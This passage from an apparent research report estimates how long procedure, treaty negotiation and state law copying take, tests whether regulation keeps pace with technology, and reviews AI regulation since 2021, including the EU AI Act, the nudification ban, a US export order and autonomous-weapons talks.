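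Pandemic rulemaking is weak evidence of how fast a government could restrict a dangerous technology. Thirty of the 55 rules set the terms of one loan programme for small businesses, under statutes that required the agency to skip the usual notice. Businesses waiting for loans had no reason to sue over the missing comment period, but employers and manufacturers facing a new restriction often would.

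OSHA can issue a temporary emergency standard without the normal rulemaking procedure if workers face a grave danger. According to GAO, it did not use this power between 1983 and 2012 because officials found the required evidence so hard to assemble. In November 2021, OSHA used it to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked the standard two months later.

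Emergency rulemaking can shorten the procedure only once officials agree that there is a crisis, so it does nothing about the years before anyone sees the harm. Officials might never have found good cause for a hazard like lead, which did its damage gradually and invisibly. The shortcut can also speed up repeals. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to use good cause, where the law allowed, to repeal regulations without taking comments first.

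### How long treaties take

Statistics on treaty negotiations are much scarcer. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, collected data on 170 agreements because researchers knew so little about what happens during the bargaining. Their database records how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) studied 168 multilateral agreements to see what makes negotiations longer. When an international organisation made the first proposal, negotiations were longer for security agreements and shorter for others, probably because governments are willing to let an organisation draft rules on shipping or health but want to control any text that limits their weapons.

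*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that expire or are otherwise short-term. Negotiators have more reason to hold out over terms that will bind their countries permanently. A temporary agreement may also be the better choice for a technology that changes quickly, since the terms of any agreement would soon be out of date.

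Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks with more countries lasted longer. But the first world trade round, in 1947, took 23 countries only six months, while the Doha round, which began in 2001, was still unfinished a decade later. As with the UN space committee, the number of members only partly explains how long talks take. The 1947 talks were mostly about tariffs, and later rounds also covered subjects such as services and patents.

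None of these studies compares treaties on fast- and slow-developing technologies, so they cannot directly test whether regulation follows a technology's own pace. A standard negotiating time is unlikely, though, because the studies show that the time varies with the subject, the parties and the commitments they make. Databases of agreements also leave out talks that never produced an agreement.

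Ratification takes more time after a treaty is adopted. Korula looked at 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 and found that it took an average of 4.2 years from adoption until a treaty was in force for a given European country. National averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 years. An earlier study of 33 agreements over seven decades found an average of 5.8 years.

Both averages are too low because the studies left out treaties that had not yet entered into force, just as the table of seven cases left out hazards that still had no rule. For example, Korula's data omit the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which entered into force in 1994, nearly twelve years later.

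One-party states in Eastern Europe and Western democracies took almost the same time to ratify treaties (an average of 4.1 years in Eastern Europe and 4.3 in the European Community), although Korula had expected a difference. Democratic parliamentary votes therefore do not seem to be the main cause of delay. The treaty's subject made much more difference. Treaties on the atmosphere, including those on the ozone layer, took 2.5 years, and treaties on the pollution of rivers and seas took 5.2. Korula suggests that press coverage, campaigners and scientists sped up the atmospheric treaties. If so, the speed of even this last formal step depends partly on how alarming the hazard looks.

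### Waiting for a political opening

Arms control negotiators may spend far longer waiting for a political opening than bargaining, as the history of the 1967 space treaty suggests. According to Bennett, an opening requires favourable relations between the main powers and a sense of urgency, which can come from a horrific use of the weapon or the threat of one. He describes most such treaties as "decades in the making". Bennett chose his ten treaties partly for wide ratification and good compliance, so his study leaves out drafts for which no opening came.

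These waits fit neither hypothesis exactly. Relations between rival powers may improve for reasons unrelated to the technology, so the wait may be no shorter when the technology matures faster. The wait is not a fixed number of years either. If openings for a treaty came at random, once in ten years on average, about a tenth of treaties would wait less than a year and about a seventh would wait more than twenty. The fixed-time hypothesis would not describe individual treaties, but the ten-year average would still belong in F, the fixed years, when estimating the effect of faster discovery, because it would stay the same however fast the technology developed.

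Unlike political change, a horrific use of a weapon will probably come sooner if the weapon spreads sooner. Suppose political change and shocking events each create an opening for regulation once every twenty years on average, so that together they create one every ten years. If technologies matured five times faster, shocking events might come every four years while political change kept its old pace, and the average wait would fall to 3.3 years. The wait would fall to two years if every opening depended on the technology, and it would stay at ten if none did.

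An opening is useful only if a text is ready. If states need five years to agree on definitions and inspection methods, they will miss an opening that comes in year three, and they may wait a long time for the next. Faster technology could make missed openings more common by bringing the crisis forward without speeding up the preparation. For this reason, Bennett argues that technical work on disarmament should continue even when no agreement is in sight.

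American regulators face a fixed political deadline because a president's term lasts four years. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) describes how new administrations increasingly undo their predecessors' rules, partly through a law that lets Congress cancel recent ones. Revesz, who until January 2025 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, found that the Biden administration responded by publishing its most important rules earlier in its last year, aiming to finish by April. That leaves about three years and three months from a president's inauguration. OSHA's average standard takes more than twice as long, so work on it spans at least one change of term and often a change of party.

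OSHA began work on a workplace heat standard in 2021, according to EHN's *OSHA heat rule advances despite Trump-era deregulation push*, and proposed it in 2024 under President Biden. ISHN (2026) reports that OSHA under President Trump held hearings in 2025, planned a supplementary proposal by December 2026 and scheduled final action for 2027. Heat is an old hazard, and nothing about it has sped up or slowed down the rule.

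### How much of a lag is procedure

The case histories allow a rough estimate of how much of a governance lag is spent on formal procedure. In the table, procedure starts at the first clear sign that lawmakers or officials had begun work on the eventual rule. For China's ban on implanting edited embryos, it starts at He Jiankui's announcement, which probably makes the procedure look longer than it was.

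| Rule | Procedure | Lag from demonstration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | About 1 year | 50 years | 2% |
| US limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | About 3 years | 52 years | 6% |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 0.7 years | 9.3 years | 8% |
| US budget rider on embryo editing, 2015 | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 14% |
| Chinese ban on implanting edited embryos, 2020 | 2.1 years | 8.5 years | 25% |
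| US drug amendments, 1962 | About 3 years | 8 years | 38% |

In the middle four cases, rulemaking or negotiation took 6 to 25 per cent of the lag, which is a reasonable range for a typical case. Using a slow agency's average does not change the share much for the longer lags. If the limits on lead had taken OSHA's average of 7.8 years of procedure within the same 52 years, the share would have been 15 per cent. Including ratification would increase the share for treaties. The Outer Space Treaty took another 0.7 years to enter into force, which raises its share to 14 per cent.

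Procedure would make up a larger share of the lag for faster technologies. Suppose a 40-year lag includes four years of procedure. If technologies matured five times faster and everything except procedure sped up equally, the lag would fall to about 11 years, and procedure would make up more than a third of it. The fixed part would probably be at least four years, since elections, relations between rival powers and slow diseases would not speed up either.

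## Long-run data on whether policy and technology have both become faster

The part of a governance lag that looks fixed today may have been longer or shorter a century ago. If institutions always took the same time to act, American states would copy one another's laws about as fast now as in 1900. Political scientists have studied this copying closely because dozens of legislatures can pass the same law, and the year each one does so is on record.

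### How fast states copy laws

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, followed 88 state programmes, 42 of them from 1870–1929 and 46 from 1930–1966. The later ones spread faster. Walker warned that a small part of the difference came from the method, because older programmes had had more time to reach the last states to adopt them, which lengthened their measured spread. A law first passed in 1950 could show a spread of at most 16 years, since the data ended in 1966. But some early laws did spread very slowly. By Grübler's count, compulsory school attendance took eighty years to reach every state.

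Walker also built a score to rank the states, which later researchers used to compare periods. Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, explain why it is poorly suited to that use. The first state to adopt a law scores 1, the last scores 0, and the others fall in between according to when they acted, so the scores would not change if every state acted twice as fast.

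Boehmke and Skinner therefore calculated an adoption rate, the number of laws a state adopts in a year divided by the number it could still adopt. Each year that a state does not adopt an available law counts as a missed opportunity, so laws that are still spreading distort the result much less.

The two measures give opposite trends for the same 137 policies. Between 1912–1958 and 1959–2009, the average Walker score fell from 0.37 to 0.28, which suggests that states adopted policies more slowly, while the adoption rate rose from 4.2 to 4.6 per cent a year, which suggests that they adopted them faster. The adoption rate is the better guide, but it shows only a small change. If a state's chance of adopting a law were constant within each period, its average wait would have fallen from about 24 years to 22.

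Boehmke and Skinner also traced the adoption rate back to 1804, using 189 policies. The rate rose by about a quarter of a percentage point every twenty years, but repeatedly doubled and then halved along the way. The peaks came in periods of reform, such as the Progressive Era and the mid-1960s. Anyone comparing a trough with the next peak would conclude that legislatures had doubled their speed within a single era.

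How fast a law spreads also depends on the kind of law. In *Building a Better Speed Trap*, Mallinson (2016) measured adoption speed on a continuous scale, rather than using the usual division into fast and slow laws, and compared speeds across periods and policy areas. Federal incentives made laws spread faster, and the effect of public attention depended on how complex the law was. Mallinson also found preliminary evidence that clusters of related laws spread faster than the average single law.

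*Policy Diffusion Speed* (Mallinson, 2022) replicated the analysis with a larger database and again found that complexity weakens the effect of public attention. The result varied a great deal between the collections of laws in the database. The replication tested these attributes of laws, not the long-run trend, so it neither confirms nor undermines the finding that states have become faster.

Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, helps explain how the average speed could rise even if no legislature worked any faster. Boushey fitted 81 policies to a model that researchers also use for the spread of new products:

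dN/dt = (a + bN)(M − N)

Here N is the number of states that have adopted a law and M is the number that could. The constant a measures the influence of outside events, such as a disaster or a federal grant, and b measures the influence of states that have already adopted the law. When a is large, many states adopt the law at once. When b dominates, adoption starts slowly and speeds up as more states join.

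If the federal government offers grants more often, the average law will spread faster even if states are no more willing to copy one another. Boushey also found that complex and costly regulations spread more slowly than simple laws with broad appeal, so an average over all laws probably overstates how fast rules on dangerous technologies spread.

### Faster adoption along party lines

In the largest recent study, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) found a bigger change than Boehmke and Skinner did. They examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, weighting the data to keep the mix of subjects the same. The chance that a state would adopt a given law in a given year rose from about 3 per cent in the early decades to 5 per cent most recently. If each rate held constant from year to year, the average wait would be 33 years at the earlier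 rate and 20 at the later one.

Most of the increase came after 2000. Within ten years, more laws reached between 11 and 20 states and fewer stayed below ten, but the share that reached more than 20 did not change.

Party politics seems to explain much of this pattern. Before 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a law if its neighbours already had. Since then, the best predictor has been whether other states controlled by the same party had adopted it. Since 2000, when one party has won the governorship and both houses of a state's legislature, the state has become more likely to pass laws that favour that party but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. DellaVigna and Kim found no such effect in earlier decades.

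Their example is Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. When it began in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four. A state's politics did not predict when it joined. Medicaid's expansion under the 2010 Affordable Care Act spread mainly to Democratic states, although the federal government paid almost all the cost and Republican states had more people who stood to benefit.

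A rule on a dangerous technology would benefit from this speed only if one party took it up, and it might then reach only half the country, which would do little about a hazard that crosses state borders. The pattern also doesn't suggest that faster technology made states pass laws faster, since there is no obvious reason why it would speed up partisan laws but not widely shared ones.

### What the speed of copying leaves out

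Studies of how states copy each other's laws measure time from when the first state passes a law. Most of a governance lag may already be over by then. For example, the half-century without workers' compensation that Ogburn described ended at about the point where these studies would start measuring.

Suppose the first state regulates a hazard 40 years after it appears, and the typical state follows 20 years later. If states start copying each other twice as fast, the typical state's lag falls from 60 years to 50, but the first state's lag stays at 40.

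Copying a law is also much easier than writing the first one. Walker mentions an Arkansas price-control statute that seventeen other states copied word for word or with minor changes. Arkansas had taken the text from a model written by the National Association of Retail Druggists. None of those legislatures had to work out what the law should say, a step that can take years for a new hazard.

The databases contain few laws about new technologies. The most common subjects in DellaVigna and Kim's sample are education, abortion, health, crime and intoxication. The data show whether a state has a law but not how strict it is, so a weak limit on a pollutant would count the same as a ban. A hazard that no state has regulated does not appear.

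### How fast technologies spread

The evidence that technology has sped up is stronger. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. They inferred when a technology arrived in each country from the shape of its usage curve, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two-thirds of the country-technology pairs.

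On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. With each decade, the delay between a new technology's invention and its adoption shrank by 4.3 years. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

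In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. Their estimates show that the acceleration has been uneven.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until countries adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
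| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all 31 technologies, the adoption lag was about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, a rate that would halve the lag roughly every 62 years. For inventions after 1990 the decline was 5.7 per cent a year, but that figure comes from only the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Each new network could use many of the previous one's masts and keep many of its customers. Solar power, by contrast, took longer to reach the average country than the telephone had.

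The electric car's figure depends on its start date. Fink and colleagues count from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but companies were already selling electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. The data on recent technologies have the same bias as the data on recent laws, because a country that adopts 4G forty years late cannot yet appear in them.

These estimates mostly describe when a technology arrives in a country, which is only the start of its maturation there. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that arrival times in rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries, while the long-run extent of use had diverged. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that countries' levels of use had converged three times as fast for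 technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Whether maturation has sped up therefore depends on whether maturation means first arrival, catching up with the leaders or reaching the same final level of use.

The evidence is weaker still within a single country. Grübler's 265 American cases took an average of 41 years to spread, and a smaller set of 117 took an average of 57.5 years. Grübler's combined average rate of change for the United States since 1800 tended to rise, with peaks around 1840, 1912 and 1970, but fell after the 1970 peak.

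Grübler offers two explanations for the rise that do not require any single technology to spread faster. The sample contains more recent cases than old ones, and a modern economy has many more technologies spreading at once. Catalytic converters took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet, at least as long as cars had taken to replace horses half a century earlier.

If technologies mostly became more numerous rather than faster, each legislature would have more new subjects to deal with, but as many years as before for each one. That is a different problem from the one the two hypotheses describe.

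### Why two falling series prove little

Laws and technologies both seem to take less time to spread than they once did, but that doesn't show that faster technology produced faster law. Any two quantities that fall steadily for a century will appear to be related, even if neither affects the other. Cheap travel, telephones and national newspapers could have helped both salespeople spread a product and lobbyists spread a bill.

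The strength of the apparent relationship is just the ratio of the two rates of decline. Fink and colleagues estimate that adoption lags fell by 1.1 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented. DellaVigna and Kim's figures imply that the average wait to copy a law fell by about 0.9 per cent a year between the 1960s and the 2010s. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an elasticity of about 0.8, which looks like good support for the technical-pace hypothesis.

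Boehmke and Skinner's figures imply that the wait fell by only 0.2 per cent a year, which gives an elasticity below 0.2 and seems to support the fixed-time hypothesis. The result therefore depends on the choice of database. Both calculations would also give the same answers even if technology had no influence on legislation.

Faster lawmaking also does not refute the fixed-time hypothesis, which requires only that the delay be the same for fast and slow technologies in a given period. The delay can change from one century to the next. Suppose every technology of the 1920s was regulated after 20 years and every technology of the 2020s is regulated after 12, however quickly it matures. Institutions would have become much faster, but within each decade the delay would still be the same for a technology that matured in five years as for one that took fifty.

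The long-run data count against the idea that institutions always move at the same pace. They don't show whether a technology that matures faster than its contemporaries is regulated sooner.

### Comparing technologies of the same era

A better test would compare technologies that appeared at about the same time, so that they faced similar legislatures, courts and newspapers. A researcher would collect the governance lag L and the maturation time T for each one and fit

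ln L = a + e ln T + u

where u is the part of the lag that maturation time does not explain. Each era has its own value of a, which absorbs any general change in the speed of institutions. The slope e is the lag elasticity, which is 0 under the fixed-time hypothesis and 1 under the technical-pace hypothesis.

None of the studies described above runs this regression. Fink and colleagues come closest by regressing the logarithm of the adoption lag on the year of invention, but they measure when a technology arrives rather than when a rule does. DellaVigna and Kim model the arrival of laws but do not include the speed of any technology as an explanatory variable.

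### Too few cases

Three of the earlier cases, CFCs, leaded petrol and thalidomide, have both a lag and a maturation time. The best-fitting line through them has a slope of about 1.05, almost exactly what the technical-pace hypothesis predicts. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 9, so the estimate is too imprecise to support the hypothesis.

A convincing test would need many more technologies. If lags typically differ from the line by a factor of 2.7 and maturation times vary around their average by a factor of two, narrowing the interval to half a unit on either side would require more than 30 technologies. Accounting for differences in the type of harm and the availability of substitutes, which seemed to matter more than speed in the case histories, would require even more.

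Researchers could get more data by following the same technology in many countries. They could use Comin and Hobijn's method to get an adoption date for each country, then check whether countries where cars spread faster also regulated them sooner. This would hold the type of hazard constant. But countries copy one another's laws, so fifty countries provide much less information than fifty independent cases. Rich countries may also both buy cars and write rules sooner, for unrelated reasons.

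### Technologies without a rule

A technology that has not been regulated has no lag to enter in the regression, and leaving it out biases the slope as well as the average. For technologies that first appeared in 1990, the longest lag that could be observed by 2026 is 36 years. If the technical-pace hypothesis were true, a technology that matured in ten years might have a lag of about ten, and the data would include it. A technology that takes fifty years to mature would usually still be unregulated in 2026, and the data would include it only if its rule had come unusually early. The slow technologies in the data would therefore have misleadingly short lags, and the estimated slope would be too close to 0.

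Event-history analysis, which Pavalko used on workmen's compensation laws, largely solves this problem, but it creates another if some technologies will never need a rule. Counting the electric can opener as a technology yet to be regulated would make governments seem slower than they are. Boehmke and Skinner face the same problem with states that would never adopt a particular law, and suggest a statistical model that estimates the share of such states.

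Rules that arrive before the technology have negative lags, which have no logarithm. Dropping these rules would remove the bans on germline editing that preceded CRISPR by more than twenty years. The linear formula L = F + cT can include negative lags, and its intercept, F, directly estimates the fixed number of years. It would make sense to fit both the logarithmic and linear versions.

### Regulation that changes the speed of technology

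The regression treats maturation time as a cause of the lag, but regulation also affects how quickly a technology matures, as Jasanoff's idea of co-production implies. When early, strict rules slow a technology down, they lower the estimated slope and could even make it negative. Regulation can also speed a technology up. Catalytic converters spread quickly through the American car fleet partly because emission standards left manufacturers little choice.

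A researcher could reduce this problem by measuring maturation in countries that had not yet regulated the technology. Another approach is to use something that affects how fast a technology spreads but has little to do with legislators, such as, perhaps, the working life of the equipment it replaces. Grübler's comparison of horses and cars suggests that people often wait for old equipment to wear out before they switch. Working life would not help with a hazard such as an engineered pathogen, which does not replace any equipment.

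### Errors in the dates

Maturation time is hard to measure, and the estimates for nuclear power ranged from 6 to 31 years. Random errors in measuring T flatten the slope. If the errors in ln T varied as much as the true values do, an elasticity of 1 would appear as 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that half the lag is fixed when none of it is.

Errors in the start date instead make the slope too high when the lag and the maturation time are both measured from the demonstration. For example, moving the start of nuclear power from 1954 back to 1942 adds 12 years to both. If a researcher dates some demonstrations too early and others too late, long lags will tend to go with long maturation times even where the two are unrelated.

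Counting the lag from first sale or visible harm would avoid that shared error, but which hypothesis the data seem to support can depend on the starting point. A researcher would have to report the slope for each starting point, and a forecast that counts from first sale, for example, could use only the slope measured from first sale.

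## Observation of a current case: the regulation of AI since 2021

AI is developing unusually fast, and researchers can date each step in its regulation as it happens instead of reconstructing the dates decades later. Since 2021 governments have responded to it with a comprehensive law, a narrow ban, an executive order to one company and treaty talks. The quickest of these responses took three days, while the slowest has gone on for more than 13 years without producing a rule. This range is evidence against the idea that a technology's pace decides when its rules arrive, because the responses would then have taken roughly similar times.

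### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few practices and placed most of its duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme well, because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes hurried efforts to work generative AI into the bill before the EU adopted it in 2024.

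| Stage | Date | Years after proposal | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | June 2024 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7.3 | 5.7 |

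Counting from the proposal measures how long the legislative procedure took rather than how far regulation lagged behind the technology. Counting from ChatGPT's release gives a governance lag for general-purpose models but means little for the high-risk uses, which had caused concern much earlier. In May 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported that software some American courts used to predict reoffending had wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Counting from that report, the Act took 8.2 years to enter into force, and its duties on such systems will apply after 11.5 years.

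The EU adopted a binding law on general-purpose models within two years of ChatGPT's release, but this is weaker support for the technical-pace hypothesis than the timing suggests, because the bill was already 19 months old when ChatGPT appeared. Senator Kefauver's drug bill similarly predated the alarm over thalidomide. If the EU had started from nothing in November 2022 and taken the same 3.1 years, it would have adopted the law in January 2026.

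The Commission can already enforce the provisions on general-purpose models, which legislators added late, but the high-risk duties from the original proposal do not yet apply. A single office can supervise the few companies that make the largest models, while the high-risk duties cover far more products and depend on technical standards and on authorities in every member state. This difference is a simpler explanation for the order than the idea that the law keeps up best with the fastest technology.

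The official reason for the postponement is that those standards and authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation appeared nine days before the first high-risk duties were due, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Politics also played a part. Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the change through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release that legislators were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" to help European companies.

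Neither reason has much to do with how fast AI is developing. The high-risk duties will apply 3.5 to 4.1 years after the law's adoption, which is longer than the EU took to pass it. Tables of historical lags that stop at adoption, like the one for asbestos, cars and CFCs, leave out such waits.

### The ban on nudification apps

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic fake nude. The ban applies to systems intended for this purpose. It also applies to any system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images, or images of child sexual abuse, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

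Members of the European Parliament added the ban by amendment to the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, as the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

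Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to worldwide outrage over sexualised images from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The outrage began around the start of January 2026, about seven months before the ban became law and eleven months before it applied.

But the harm was older than that. An app called DeepNude, which undressed photographs of women, appeared in June 2019, and journalists exposed it within days. In September 2023, police in the Spanish town of Almendralejo investigated fake nudes of more than twenty local girls. The lag to the ban's entry into force is 7.1 years from DeepNude and 2.9 from the Spanish case. As with cars and the ozone hole, counting from the last alarm captures only the end of the process. (In May 2024 the EU had also told its members to make sharing such images a crime, but gave them until June 2027 to do so.)

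The timing partly fits the technical-pace hypothesis, since the decisive scandal came once a tool built into a large social network could make these images. If image generators had improved more slowly, the scandal would probably have come later. The quick response afterwards had more to do with circumstances than with the pace of the technology. A suitable bill was already under negotiation, the approaching August deadline gave both sides a reason to finish it, and hardly anybody defended the apps. The US budget rider on embryo editing passed quickly for similar reasons.

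Enforcement has only begun, and for the people in the photographs the lag lasts until the nudification sites close. Nine of the ten most popular sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, and that its guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 2027.

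### Export controls on two AI models

The American company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

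Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control statute. The regulations implementing it allow officials to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Like emergency rulemaking, this process skips the public comment period. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Just Security, a legal policy journal, calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

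The legal basis was plausible but uncertain. Somebody who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, so it is unclear whether the company has exported anything. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

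On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility harms security and confuses allies, who gained and lost access within days.

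The order came three days after the release of Fable 5, or about two months after Anthropic's limited release of an earlier Mythos model in April first raised alarm about that model's hacking ability. But the order applied to only one company, so the binding rule here is the 2018 statute. The statute came almost eight years before the models, which makes the lag negative, as it was for Britain's 1990 embryo law, which preceded CRISPR.

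The United States still has no general rule written for such models. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls turned this request into "de facto licensing". If so, controls that lasted less than three weeks may affect companies' behaviour for a long time. Rozenshtein thinks that Congress needs to set standards and a defined process, which would take much longer than issuing a letter.

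### Autonomous weapons

Since about 2009, campaigners have sought international limits on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. According to Chesterman, a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject in 2014, and an expert group has met every year since 2017. Much of the delay came from disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon and as meaningful human control.

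On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). All 128 parties had to agree, so the final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, reports that seven countries had pushed for a binding treaty within a year.

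The lag so far is more than 13 years from the 2013 call for a moratorium, or about 30 years from the Harpy, an Israeli drone on sale in the 1990s that can find and attack radars by itself. Even if the experts finish on time and states adopt a binding text at once, the lag from 2013 will reach 15 years.

Members of the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, but no army depended on those lasers, whereas several armies now want autonomous weapons or already use them. Chesterman observes that the more able states are to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have been to accept even non-binding commitments.

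### Whether the instrument sets the pace

| Response | Count starts at | Count ends at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order | Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | Order, June 2026 | 3 days |
| EU nudification ban | Grok images, January 2026 | In force, July 2026 | 7 months |
| EU nudification ban | DeepNude, June 2019 | In force, July 2026 | 7.1 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | In force, August 2024 | 1.7 years |
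| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Report on court software, May 2016 | In force, August 2024 | 8.2 years |
| Autonomous weapons rules | Call for a moratorium, 2013 | No rule yet | More than 13 years |

The type of legal instrument clearly affects how long regulation takes. A single department could issue the export order, while an EU regulation needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states' governments, and a weapons protocol needs the consent of every party to the convention. These differences in procedure are much larger than any plausible difference in how fast the technologies matured.

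But the instrument can't fully explain the speed of regulation, because the same instrument has produced very different speeds. In Regulation 2026/1744, the same legislators voted at once to introduce the nudification ban, within seven months of the Grok scandal, and to delay the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. The ban had few opponents and did not depend on new technical standards, while the high-risk duties affected many companies and could not work well without such standards. Under the weapons convention, there is a similar contrast between lasers and autonomous weapons.

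Governments also choose which instrument to use. Officials used an export order because they thought the danger was urgent and that one company could remove it, so the order was fast partly because of the hazard itself. No single government could have imposed a worldwide limit on autonomous weapons by letter.

The legal instrument seems to set the shortest possible delay, while politics and preparatory work determine how much longer the real delay is. The pace of the technology mostly affects when the alarm comes. In the formula L = F + cT, the fixed delay F would be a few days for an executive order, between half a year and several years for an EU law, and perhaps decades for a treaty.

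If faster technology leads governments to rely more on executive orders, the measured lags will shorten even though legislatures and treaty conferences act no faster. These controls may also be easier to reverse, as the June order was.

### What European experts expected

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi to ask European specialists in AI policy what they thought would happen. This type of survey runs in several rounds and is meant to bring out disagreements about policy as well as agreement. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part, with 22 in the first round, 19 in the second and 12 in both. Most worked in universities, think tanks or EU institutions, and very few came from industry.

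Eighteen of the 22 first-round respondents (about 81 per cent) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and nobody thought it unlikely. Only 28 per cent expected robust global governance of AI by 2030, though 86 per cent wanted it. Respondents were split on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would suit more capable general-purpose systems.

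The survey can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because late rules leave gaps under both. The respondents did not estimate a lag in years or say whether slower technologies would be regulated later. One objected that the idea of law always lagging behind innovation is old and "not universally true".

Their views on what keeps regulation up to date are more useful. In the second round, 84 per cent rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important, ahead of powers to update the law. For a technology-neutral definition of AI, the figure was 61 per cent. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, came last. The late standards and the nudification sites that stayed online support this emphasis on implementation.

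The respondents were less prepared for sudden executive action. In 2024, 82 per cent were neutral or doubtful about whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons within a few years. Two years later, the United States forced two models off the market, though only briefly and on national security grounds.

### A proposal to track the lag as it happens

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes measuring the delay while a technology spreads. The subject is embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, and the main concern is their effect on workers. Liu divides the delay into three parts:

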